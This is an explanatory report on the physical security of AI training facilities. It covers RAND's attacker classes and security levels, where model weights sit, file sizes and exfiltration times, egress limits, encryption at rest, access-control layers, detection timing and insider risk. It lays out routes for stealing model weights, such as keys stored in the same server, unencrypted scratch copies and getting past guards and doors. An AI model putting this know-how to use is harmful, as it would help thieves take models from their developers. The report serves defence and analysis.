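# Physical security of AI training infrastructure

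## What is in an AI training facility, and who would want to get at it?

Physical security for AI training means protecting buildings, machines and storage media from people who can touch them or get near them. It includes fences, guards and locked doors, as well as encryption, tamper-resistant hardware, backup power, secure transport and the destruction of old drives. It overlaps with cybersecurity because an intruder who gets into a server room can break into the network by plugging a small device into a server.

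An AI training facility is a data centre that connects thousands of specialised chips to work on a single job for weeks, whereas an ordinary data centre runs many unrelated jobs for many customers. The training job produces a model, which is stored as a file.

### From the fence inwards

An AI training facility typically sits behind a fence and a gatehouse. Its power and cooling equipment includes a substation that takes power from the grid, backup generators and their fuel, and pumps and chillers that carry heat away. Computers control nearly all of this equipment, along with the door locks, cameras and fire protection. These control systems are called operational technology (OT). An attacker who takes control of them could disrupt the facility by switching off the cooling, without entering the computer rooms.

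The building has offices, a loading dock and one or more data halls, which are large rooms filled with rows of racks. A rack is a steel cabinet, usually taller than a person. Servers slide into it as trays, and each server carries ordinary processors, memory, some drives and several accelerators. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package and is fast memory that holds the model while the chip works on it.

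NVIDIA's newest rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors, 20.7 terabytes of HBM (288 gigabytes per GPU) and 54 terabytes of conventional memory in one cabinet, according to NVIDIA. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, noted in August 2026 that these specifications were still preliminary. Supermicro, one of the firms that build the rack, cools it with liquid, so it needs plumbing as well as cables. NVIDIA says the trays inside are modular and cable-free, which helps technicians and would presumably also help an intruder remove one.

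Rack prices are less certain. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, gives an estimate of $7.8 million for the parts, about a quarter of it for memory. 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, citing the trade paper DigiTimes, reports that racks sell for up to $8.8 million. Neither figure is a list price. At the lower figure, each GPU and its share of the rest of the rack come to a little over $100,000. Not every rack holds GPUs. Hashrate Index describes a full Vera Rubin installation as 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs, which would fill only 16 NVL72 racks. The other 24 do different work, such as networking and data management.

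*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of a facility into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, with very fast links inside each rack and a separate high-speed network between racks. The storage zone holds training data and models, on anything from drives inside the servers to huge shared pools. The access zone connects the facility to the outside world, and administrators configure and monitor everything else from the management zone. Data enter and leave through gateway machines. Some high-security sites cap the speed of these gateways, and a cap on outgoing data is called an egress limit.

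This machinery exists to produce model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. During training, the system also regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, often with the extra data needed to resume. Checkpoints are necessary because hardware at this density fails daily and sometimes hourly, as Guo and Tomlinson report, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. As a result, technicians and spare parts must keep coming and going, and copies of the model build up in storage as well as in the accelerators' memory.

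### What an attacker might be after

Some thieves want only the hardware. Accelerators are expensive, scarce and easy to resell. RAND (2024) cites a data facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The same amount of equipment from a current AI rack would be worth far more.

Other attackers want to copy or change the information in the facility. Guo and Tomlinson count model theft and data poisoning among the major threats. Copying is harder to notice than tampering because the original stays in place. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

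An attacker may also want to shut the facility down, and could do so by interfering with its power or cooling controls. Long training runs are fragile, which helps a saboteur.

Each aim requires different defences. For example, encrypting drives does not prevent the theft of accelerators, and a second power line does not prevent someone from copying files.

Weights get most of the attention because they pack the whole cost of training into one object. RAND quoted $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of them models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Running a stolen model is very cheap by comparison. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The thief would also need the architecture, the design into which the numbers fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights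 themselves. From then on the developer's safeguards count for nothing: it can no longer refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. (Where a developer has already published the weights, RAND sees no value in guarding any particular copy.)

Training methods and code are also worth stealing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the 2024 report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use stolen methods can improve every model they train afterwards.

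Recipes are also harder to lock up. They are in source code, in documents, on screens and in people's heads, and a researcher can give one away while chatting at a party. The sequel lists 44 ways of acquiring them, including reading over someone's shoulder and watching from outside the building. This complicates the guard force's job, because offices, homes and conference hotels also need protection.

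### RAND's attackers, levels and routes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the common vocabulary for these threats. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and on a search of the public record for real attacks. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are standard digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it altogether. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, "nontrivial" access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees.

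RAND sorts attackers by resources rather than motive to judge who could use which route. It defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
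| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people of varied skills, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns, which for a state may include infrastructure built over decades. OC3 groups a criminal syndicate with a disgruntled employee who has little money or hacking skill but does have a badge, because RAND judges that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its opponents, but makes the weaker claim that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

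Seven of the 38 vectors fall under unauthorised physical access. The three in the category of nontrivial access also often require a person or device nearby: entry to an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), eavesdropping, and side-channel attacks, which infer data from the electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic signals a machine gives off, or from other traces of its operation. Supply-chain and human-intelligence attacks can, but need not, put a tampered part or a recruited employee inside the building.

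RAND scored each vector for each class of attacker, using a rounded consensus of the experts' opinions. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

| Route | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices, such as USB sticks | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
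| Access to staff devices in other places | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs and lone professionals have almost no chance of succeeding in person; at best, they can leave an infected USB stick for somebody to pick up. A syndicate or an insider (OC3) has roughly even odds of reaching a sensitive machine directly. In one of RAND's cases, attackers posing as overnight janitors fitted keystroke recorders to computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. OC3 attackers are more likely to succeed by bribing staff (a score of 4) or extorting them (also 4), and much less likely to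 succeed with an armed break-in (1).

By a count of the full table, nine of the 38 vectors get the lowest score for every class up to OC3 and a higher one for a state (RAND counts eight in its text). Five of the nine are in the table above: evading electronic locks and cameras, defeating tamper-resistant hardware, side channels, armed break-in and military takeover. A large share of what a developer must add to defend against states is therefore physical. Military takeover gets a low score because the scores reflect an attacker's willingness to accept the consequences as well as its ability to succeed, and the prospect of retaliation makes a takeover unlikely. RAND thinks that seizing a data centre would not be too difficult for an army, and cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

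These numbers assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to defeat, so they don't measure how well AI companies protect themselves today. An attack counts as a success if it makes progress towards the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. Each figure is also for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about two times in three. The experts disagreed far more about physical, supply-chain and human routes than about ordinary hacking, and side channels were among the most disputed items. The physical scores are therefore best read as a ranking.

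The threat may also have changed since 2024. An essay by contributors to the RAND report, published by the US think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. That would blur the distinctions between the lower classes of attacker, though more for hacking than for break-ins, which still require people on site.

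RAND calls its lists of measures for the security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. Its experts disagreed about what it would take to stop a state, with views ranging from the SL3 measures being sufficient to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so they do not grade a facility's resistance to someone stealing accelerators, poisoning a dataset or disabling the cooling plant. Most of RAND's analysis of states also assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND expects developers to have a significantly harder time if the threat is the host country's own intelligence services.

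## How could stealing a drive or a server mean stealing the model?

Because the weights are a file, a thief can steal the model by taking a drive that holds a complete copy, provided they can read it. Most drives in a data centre probably don't meet both conditions. Which ones do depends on how the operator stores, moves and encrypts its files.

### Where the copies are

The main copy of a finished model normally sits in object storage, a service that keeps files on a large pool of drives and delivers them over the network. The service splits every file into pieces and spreads them over many drives, with some duplication so that no file is lost when a drive fails. Each drive therefore holds fragments of many unrelated files, and a thief who stole one would get only scraps of the model, even if the operator had encrypted nothing.

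Checkpoints usually go to fast shared storage first. Each group of accelerators writes its own part, so a checkpoint is spread over many drives. Engineers keep many old checkpoints so they can go back to one if a run goes wrong.

The servers that run the finished model for users make a better target. Fetching terabytes over the network at every restart is slow, so operators often keep a copy of the model on the drives inside the server. If the whole model fits in one server, that copy may well be complete. A backup has to be complete to be useful, and it may be stored in a different building with fewer guards.

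In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' laptops and other personal hardware still sometimes held model weights, though she expected companies to move the weights back into the data centre. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people who want US developers to have the option of SL5 security. A laptop with a 4-terabyte drive can store a very large model, although it could not run one at a useful speed.

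| Where the weights are | Does the copy survive loss of power? | Is it normally encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Yes | Yes, by default at the big cloud companies |
| Checkpoints on shared storage | Yes | Often, but it depends on the operator's set-up |
| Drives inside servers | Yes | Varies; temporary "scratch" space is a common gap |
| Backups | Yes | Usually |
| HBM, while the model runs | No | Generally not |
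| Staff laptops and workstations | Yes | Usually, but readable while the user is logged in |

Unlike a drive, HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs a server and takes it gets expensive chips but no weights from that memory. To get the weights from HBM, an attacker has to work on the server while it is still running.

A popular model also exists in many places. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A version of Claude for national-security customers runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Selling a model through several clouds generally means keeping copies in several companies' buildings, and a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded copy. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive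 data" as a separate attack vector.

The cloud companies' own staff are part of this problem because they can walk up to the machines. The forum essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's published set of rules for how much protection each model needs.) Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that partners hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including safeguards against insiders and logical separation from other work. The requirement is sensible, but outsiders can't check how well the partners meet it.

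### How big is a model?

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes per parameter. Leading developers mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so this section uses a round figure of one trillion. That gives a file size in the terabytes, which is plausible because RAND cited an estimate that put GPT-4 in that range, and Anthropic described its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February report.

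Many developers train in a format that uses 2 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding each parameter to 1 byte halves that to 1 TB, usually with little effect on quality. Rounding to half a byte reduces it to 0.5 TB, with a greater risk of making the model worse.

A checkpoint is much bigger if developers need to resume training from it. In a common set-up, the training software keeps 12 bytes per parameter: a precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages that determine how far to adjust the parameter at the next step. Also saving the 2-byte working copy and the latest 2-byte correction brings the total to 16 bytes. A trillion-parameter checkpoint is therefore roughly 12 to 16 TB, or less if the developer stores the averages more coarsely. A thief who only wants to run the model needs to keep just 2 TB.

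One person could carry enough storage for any of these sizes in a bag. Data-centre drives that hold about 122 TB and fit in a coat pocket have been on sale since 2025. One of them could hold about 60 copies of the 2 TB model, or eight resumable checkpoints of 14 TB each.

The model's size is closer to the capacity of accelerator memory. A server with eight GPUs of 288 gigabytes each has 2.3 TB of HBM, so the 2 TB model fits with little space left for the data it processes. One tray from a Vera Rubin rack, with four such GPUs, has 1.15 TB and could hold the 1-byte version. The operator might well spread the model over more machines to make it run faster, in which case each server may hold only part of it.

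### Carrying the model out or sending it

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. A network connection of 10 gigabits per second moves that in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, which is slower than most home broadband, the transfer takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The times in the table assume that the thief has the whole connection.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
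|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 byte per parameter | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Weights, 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Resumable checkpoint, 14 bytes per parameter | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours | 13 days | 3.5 years |

Now suppose someone copies the 2 TB file onto a portable drive at 1 gigabyte per second, which takes a little over half an hour, and then takes it away by car for an hour. Someone who removes a drive that already holds the file can skip the copying. Either way, the thief can move the file the same day, regardless of the speed of the building's internet connection.

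If the network is fast and unrestricted, a thief has little reason to go near the building, because they can send the file from another country in half an hour. An egress limit, or cap on outgoing data, makes stealing physical media relatively more attractive. Lowering the available speed from 10 gigabits to 1 megabit per second makes the network transfer 10,000 times slower but doesn't slow down a thief who carries out a drive.

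The limit is still worth having because it removes the easier attack. The remaining attack requires a person on site, and RAND's experts thought it almost hopeless for amateurs and lone professionals. But if a developer tightens the network and neglects the doors, the drives and the staff, physical access becomes the weak point, and the people most likely to exploit it are those who already have a badge.

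Egress limits also have weaknesses. A thief can shrink the file before sending it, and at half a byte per parameter the 185 days become 46. The cap has to cover every way out, including the connections administrators use, and still leave room for legitimate traffic. At roughly four characters per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens of plain text a second. That could be plenty for a site that only trains models, but a site that answers millions of users would need far more. RAND argues more generally that commercial models have to be online nearly all the time, which restricts how far a company can isolate them.

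The developer must also get the weights out of the training site to use them elsewhere. It can carry them out on drives, or it can exempt one fast connection from the cap, but that connection then needs its own protection. Isolated networks make the use of drives more likely. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. A model can enter such a network only on physical media or through a tightly controlled link. Better isolation may therefore mean that people have a good reason to carry a copy more often.

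### Egress limits in use

Anthropic has written the most about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Its 2025 report describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around these systems and calls them more unusual and experimental than the rest of its security programme. Unlike ordinary secrets, which are small enough to slip out unnoticed, the weights are so large that sending them through a narrow connection should take long enough for the security team to see the unusual traffic and block it.

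The company expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to remove weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems, but it did not claim to have reached that point. It reported that setting limits had already helped with detecting intrusions generally, because engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

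Anthropic's February 2026 report still listed egress limits first among ten notable controls, and said that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by ai.rud.is that summarises the company's next report, says the list appeared again that August. Anthropic had added caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the egress limit has exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the control also don't give a speed, and the table above shows how much the delay depends on it. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would delay a thief by an afternoon.

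OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a "deny-by-default egress policy", under which its research systems can contact only outside addresses that the company has approved. The company keeps the list short by using private network links instead of internet routes. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that unreleased weights get further protection, including egress restrictions and a requirement that several people approve any grant of access. A speed cap complements the list of approved addresses because it applies to every address, so it also slows down a thief who has taken control of an approved one.

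The strictest egress limit is no connection at all. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw its bandwidth controls as a step in that direction. In May 2026, it wrote in the update log of its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. But by 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

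The same entry says that most of the effort went into these prototypes and that the company did not focus on physical security to match, "in favor of other work". That is reasonable for a prototype, but it would be a serious weakness in a working air-gapped system, where most of the remaining ways to steal the model involve people and the things they carry. On the same day, Anthropic added a goal for data-centre physical security to the roadmap, citing the growth of its own data centres.

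According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August report argues that stealing weights also becomes more tempting as developers close off other ways to get at a model's abilities. They can do this with stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

### How encryption at rest works

Encryption at rest means scrambling data on a storage device so that the device is unreadable without a key. The hard part is keeping the key away from the thief while letting hundreds of servers use it every day. Large systems normally do this with two layers of keys:

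1. The storage system generates a random data key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a second key, called the wrapping key. The storage system keeps the wrapped data key next to the file and deletes the plain version.
3. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the encrypting and decrypting internally and does not let the key out.
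4. A server that needs the model sends the wrapped data key to the key management service and proves its identity. A strict operator may also demand attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of what it is and what software it has loaded.
5. If the rules allow the request, the security module unwraps the data key and the service returns it over an encrypted connection. The server uses it to decrypt the weights and keeps it in memory for as long as it needs to.

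With this arrangement, the security module processes only a tiny key rather than terabytes of weights. The operator can cut off a server by changing one rule, and has a log of every request. The operator can also make data unrecoverable by destroying the keys, which matters when drives are retired.

A thief has no realistic chance of guessing the data key. There are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible 256-bit keys, and a trillion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10<sup>45</sup> years to try them all.

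So it is fair to call a stolen drive useless as a source of weights if the thief has only the drive, the key is stored elsewhere, and the thief can't make the key service release it. This is usually the case when an opportunist grabs a few drives from an unlocked rack or a courier loses a backup.

### When encryption does not help

The most common weakness in drive encryption is probably storing the key in the same server as the drive. Operators may do this, using another drive or a chip on the circuit board, so that the server can restart by itself after a power cut. This protects the data if a thief takes only the encrypted drive, but a stolen server may unlock its own drives when the thief plugs it in elsewhere. Drives with built-in encryption have a similar weakness, because they decrypt everything for any machine they are plugged into unless the operator has set a password.

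Requiring the server to fetch its key over the facility's internal network solves this, because a stolen server can't reach the key service from outside the facility. The protection fails if the thief also takes the hardware that runs the key service. That is unlikely at a large site, where the security modules can be in a separate locked room. The risk is more realistic at a small site, where a single rack might contain both the servers and the machine that holds their keys.

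Operators can easily forget that scratch space may hold copies of the weights. When engineers convert weights from one format to another, split them up for a new kind of server or copy them for a test, the software leaves temporary files behind. The operator may have left the drives that hold these files unencrypted to save time, or because nobody thought of them as storage. A readable copy of the model can then sit on a local drive even if the object store has excellent key management. This could become more of a concern as developers build their own facilities, because the big clouds encrypt their storage by default, while a company that runs its own bare servers has to set up encryption itself.

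Encryption also doesn't stop an insider who is authorized to decrypt the model. An engineer with permission to load it receives the decrypted weights and can copy them to a portable drive if the machine allows that. Anthropic addresses this risk with two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also restricts where its cloud systems can write weights, which makes stray copies less likely.

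These measures make it harder for one person to act alone, but Anthropic's current level of protection explicitly does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Encryption at rest does least to stop these people. RAND suggests making the group smaller. Most people who use a model's weights don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that lets them work with the model and resists copying.

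OpenAI has proposed that accelerators prove their identity cryptographically and that the weights stay encrypted until they are loaded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. If decryption happened inside the accelerator, the server's ordinary processor, memory and scratch drives would never contain a readable copy, and a thief would gain much less by stealing the server. The weights would still be readable in the accelerator's HBM, so an attacker would have to target the chip while it was running.

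### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly documented case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights by taking a drive or a server. RAND counted one known leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both spread online as files, without any theft of hardware, after the developers had given copies to people outside the company.

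The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that physical theft is rare. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A victim might also never notice that someone had copied a file. A burglar who steals a server to sell its chips could unknowingly take a model too. The owner would then have to work out what was on the machine and where the encryption keys were, and might not want to publish the findings.

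## Who can enter a training cluster, and how is entry controlled?

Operators of large data centres put a series of barriers between the street and the racks, and each barrier lets through fewer people than the one before. These barriers work fairly well against strangers, but technicians, cleaners, guards and builders pass through them every day for work.

### The layers of a commercial site

The big operators describe similar sites but count the security layers differently. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* lists six, starting at the property line and including the security control room and the room where staff crush old drives. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023) lists five, starting at the front door, and a visitor has to pass all of them. Equinix rents space in shared buildings to customers who bring their own servers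 (colocation), so its last layer is the gate to a customer's cage or cabinet.

Microsoft surrounds its data centres with tall steel and concrete fences and sends everyone through one well-defined entrance. CoreSite's colocation sites have 8-foot fences, according to the company's *Data Center Security*. Bollards and crash barriers keep vehicles away from the walls. A security consultant cited in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, says that data centres have long guarded against car bombs and smuggled explosives. Some have blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry.

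Employees of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have to apply for access, give a business reason and name the layer of the data centre they need to reach, according to AWS's *Data Center Controls*. Their access expires after a set time. Visitors show identification on arrival, and authorised staff escort them.

The next barrier is a mantrap, a vestibule with two doors that can't both be open at once. In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Wong (2020) describes going through Google's version, a tube-shaped "circle lock" that holds one person at a time, checks their badge and scans their eyes. CoreSite has mantraps at most but not all of its sites.

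The data hall has the strictest rules. Microsoft screens everyone for metal on the way in and out, allows only approved devices on the floor, and films the front and back of every rack. AWS makes people use their badge to leave as well as to enter. An alarm sounds if someone forces a server-room door, holds it open or goes through without authenticating. A colocation building has one more door. When ServeTheHome visited an Equinix site that houses an NVIDIA AI cluster, people needed a card to enter the data hall and again to enter their company's cage.

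| Layer | What it stops | How people get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and patrols | Passers-by and opportunists | Climbing takes seconds, and patrols can't be everywhere |
| Vehicle barriers | Ramming, and car bombs next to the building | They don't stop people on foot or approved delivery trucks |
| Reception desk | People with no approved reason to visit | A false identity or a good story, especially if an employee has approved the visit |
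| One-person vestibule | Following someone else through the door | Using another way in, such as the loading dock |
| Biometric check | Use of a lost, stolen or borrowed badge | Recruiting someone whom the scanner accepts |
| Data-hall door | Staff who don't work on the servers | Walking in behind a colleague who holds the door |
| Cage and rack locks | People who may enter the hall but not touch that machine | Misusing a key or card |
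| Cameras | Nothing directly; they help guards judge an alarm and investigate later | Acting when nobody is watching, or like someone at work |
| Metal screening on exit | Drives and parts in pockets | Sending the item out as an approved shipment |

The loading dock matters more at a training cluster than at most data centres because replacement parts keep arriving. According to Wong, Google isolates the dock from the rest of the building, approves each truck in advance and has a guard present for every shipment. A failed server leaving the building may still contain working drives, so the guard needs to know what is in the box as well as whether it is labelled.

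Microsoft keeps camera recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise, but organisations can take months or years to discover a security breach (Google, 2024). An investigator who learns after six months that someone copied a model might therefore have door logs but no video.

Outside auditors check some of these controls. AWS says that they may watch entrances, review camera footage and test the electronic locks. These checks can establish that a lock works, but protection against a burglar depends more on how long it takes to break through the door and how soon the guards arrive.

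### Why the alarm has to come early

Any barrier gives way eventually, so it is useful only if it delays an intruder until someone arrives. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, a 2021 guide for nuclear sites, gives a test for this. From the moment a sensor first detects the intruder, they must need more time to finish than the guards need to stop them. Delay before detection doesn't count because the guards aren't on their way yet.

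Suppose an intruder wants to take drives from a rack, and the guards need eight minutes to check the cameras, decide that the alarm is real, and arrive. The eight-minute figure is invented.

| What the intruder has to do | Time it takes | Time left to finish when they start this step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard from the fence | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Force the building door | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
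| Force the data-hall door | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Open the rack and remove the drives | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

The guards take eight minutes to arrive after an alarm. If only the data-hall door has an alarm, the intruder needs six more minutes when it goes off, so the guards arrive two minutes too late. If the building door also has an alarm, the intruder still needs nine minutes when it goes off, and the guards arrive with one minute to spare. A sensor on the fence gives them three minutes to spare.

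The operator could also fix the problem by making the data-hall door take three minutes longer to break, or by moving the guards closer. A stronger building door without an alarm would not help, even if it took an hour to force, because the guards would still learn of the intruder only six minutes before the intruder finished. A simple contact switch on the data-hall door would leave them three minutes instead of six, because it goes off only when the door opens.

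In an example in *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, an intruder takes 8 to 10 seconds to climb the fence, one or two minutes to get into the building, two to four minutes to break through a hardened interior door and three minutes to do the work inside. With the walk across open ground, the total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. The fence provides only about 2 per cent of that delay, so the thermal cameras along Google's perimeter may be worth more than the fence.

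Guards have a little longer to stop a thief than a saboteur, who doesn't need to escape for the attack to succeed.

Sensors sometimes miss people, so engineers work with probabilities. The IAEA handbook counts only the sensors that would give the guards enough time, and calculates the chance that at least one of them notices the intruder:

P<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − P<sub>K</sub>)

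P<sub>I</sub> is the probability of interrupting the intruder, K is the number of sensors that come early enough to allow an interruption, and P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>K</sub> are their individual chances of detection. Suppose the fence sensor detects 70 per cent of intruders, the building door 80 per cent and the data-hall door 95 per cent, but the data-hall alarm comes too late to count. The probability of interruption is then 1 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 94 per cent. The building door is the "critical detection point", the last place where an alarm still leaves enough time to interrupt the intruder.

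An intruder can choose the route, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for every way in and judge the site by the worst one. If the gate is open for deliveries and the guards there notice only 20 per cent of intruders, and 50 per cent are detected at the loading-dock door, the chance of detection on that route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. The formula also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a bribed control-room operator could ignore all of them.

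Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a version of the method from Sandia Laboratories that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. It also allows for the alarm not reaching the guards and for the guards being slow. According to the textbook appendix *EASI Model*, when there is one sensor, the analyst multiplies the chance of detection by the chance that the message gets through and by the chance that the guards arrive in time. With invented values of 80, 95 and 90 per cent, the result is 68 per cent.

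The guards then have to stop the intruder, and the IAEA handbook multiplies by the chance of that as well. If they can only watch and call the police, the response time has to include the police's journey. Microsoft and AWS describe their alarms and round-the-clock control rooms in detail but don't give response times, so an outsider can't do this calculation for a real site. (The rules for US intelligence facilities do set times for guards.)

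### Break-ins on record

*Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023), by Uptime Institute, a firm that advises and certifies data centres, cites a study that found some form of attempted entry at about one data centre in five over five years. That is about 4 per cent a year if the risk was the same every year. The figure covers data centres in general and includes failed attempts, but not entries that nobody noticed.

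The best-known series of thefts took place in Iceland in December 2017 and January 2018, when burglars stole about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centres. Police counted four burglaries, valued the computers at almost $2 million and arrested 11 people, including a security guard. Like accelerators, mining computers are valuable, portable and in demand. The stolen computers were worth a little over $3,000 each. At the rack prices given earlier, fewer than 20 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, which would fit in five server trays, would be worth as much as all the stolen computers.

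The thefts from mining sites show that organised burglars will target data centres for the hardware alone and return for more, but they don't show that a gang could do the same at a large AI campus. Mining sites tend to be cheap buildings with few staff, and an air-cooled mining computer works anywhere with power and an internet connection. A tray from a liquid-cooled rack is harder to use or sell without the rest of the rack.

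The attackers in the Chicago burglary in RAND's report incapacitated the guard, which also matters for the calculation above. If a site relies on one guard to notice an intruder and call for help, attackers can prevent both by disabling that guard.

Penetration tests, in which a company pays people to try to break in, would be better evidence because they also reveal entries that the guards missed. Equinix's *Platform Security* states that the company periodically tests its sites without warning the staff, but it doesn't give the results. Companies have good reasons to keep the results private, since a report explaining how the testers got in would help burglars. As a result, the public has operators' lists of controls and reports of a handful of burglaries, but very little data on how often a competent intruder gets in.

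### People who are supposed to be there

In the example above, a builder who is already inside the fence has passed the first sensor, so only the building door can still give a useful warning, and the chance of interruption falls from 94 to 80 per cent. A technician with a badge for the data hall starts at the rack with only three minutes of work left. No alarm would sound in time for anyone to interrupt that work, so the chance of interruption is zero.

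The IAEA handbook lists three advantages that insiders have: access, authority and knowledge. A guard supervisor, for example, might be able to tell a guard not to search a vehicle. An insider who never touches anything can still tell outsiders where the cameras are or when the shifts change.

Besides its own technicians, the operator of a training cluster may have to admit electricians, plumbers for the liquid cooling, and engineers from the server manufacturer. Cleaners often work when few others are around, which is presumably why the attackers at Sumitomo's bank in London posed as janitors. Uptime Institute notes that guards are commonly contractors too.

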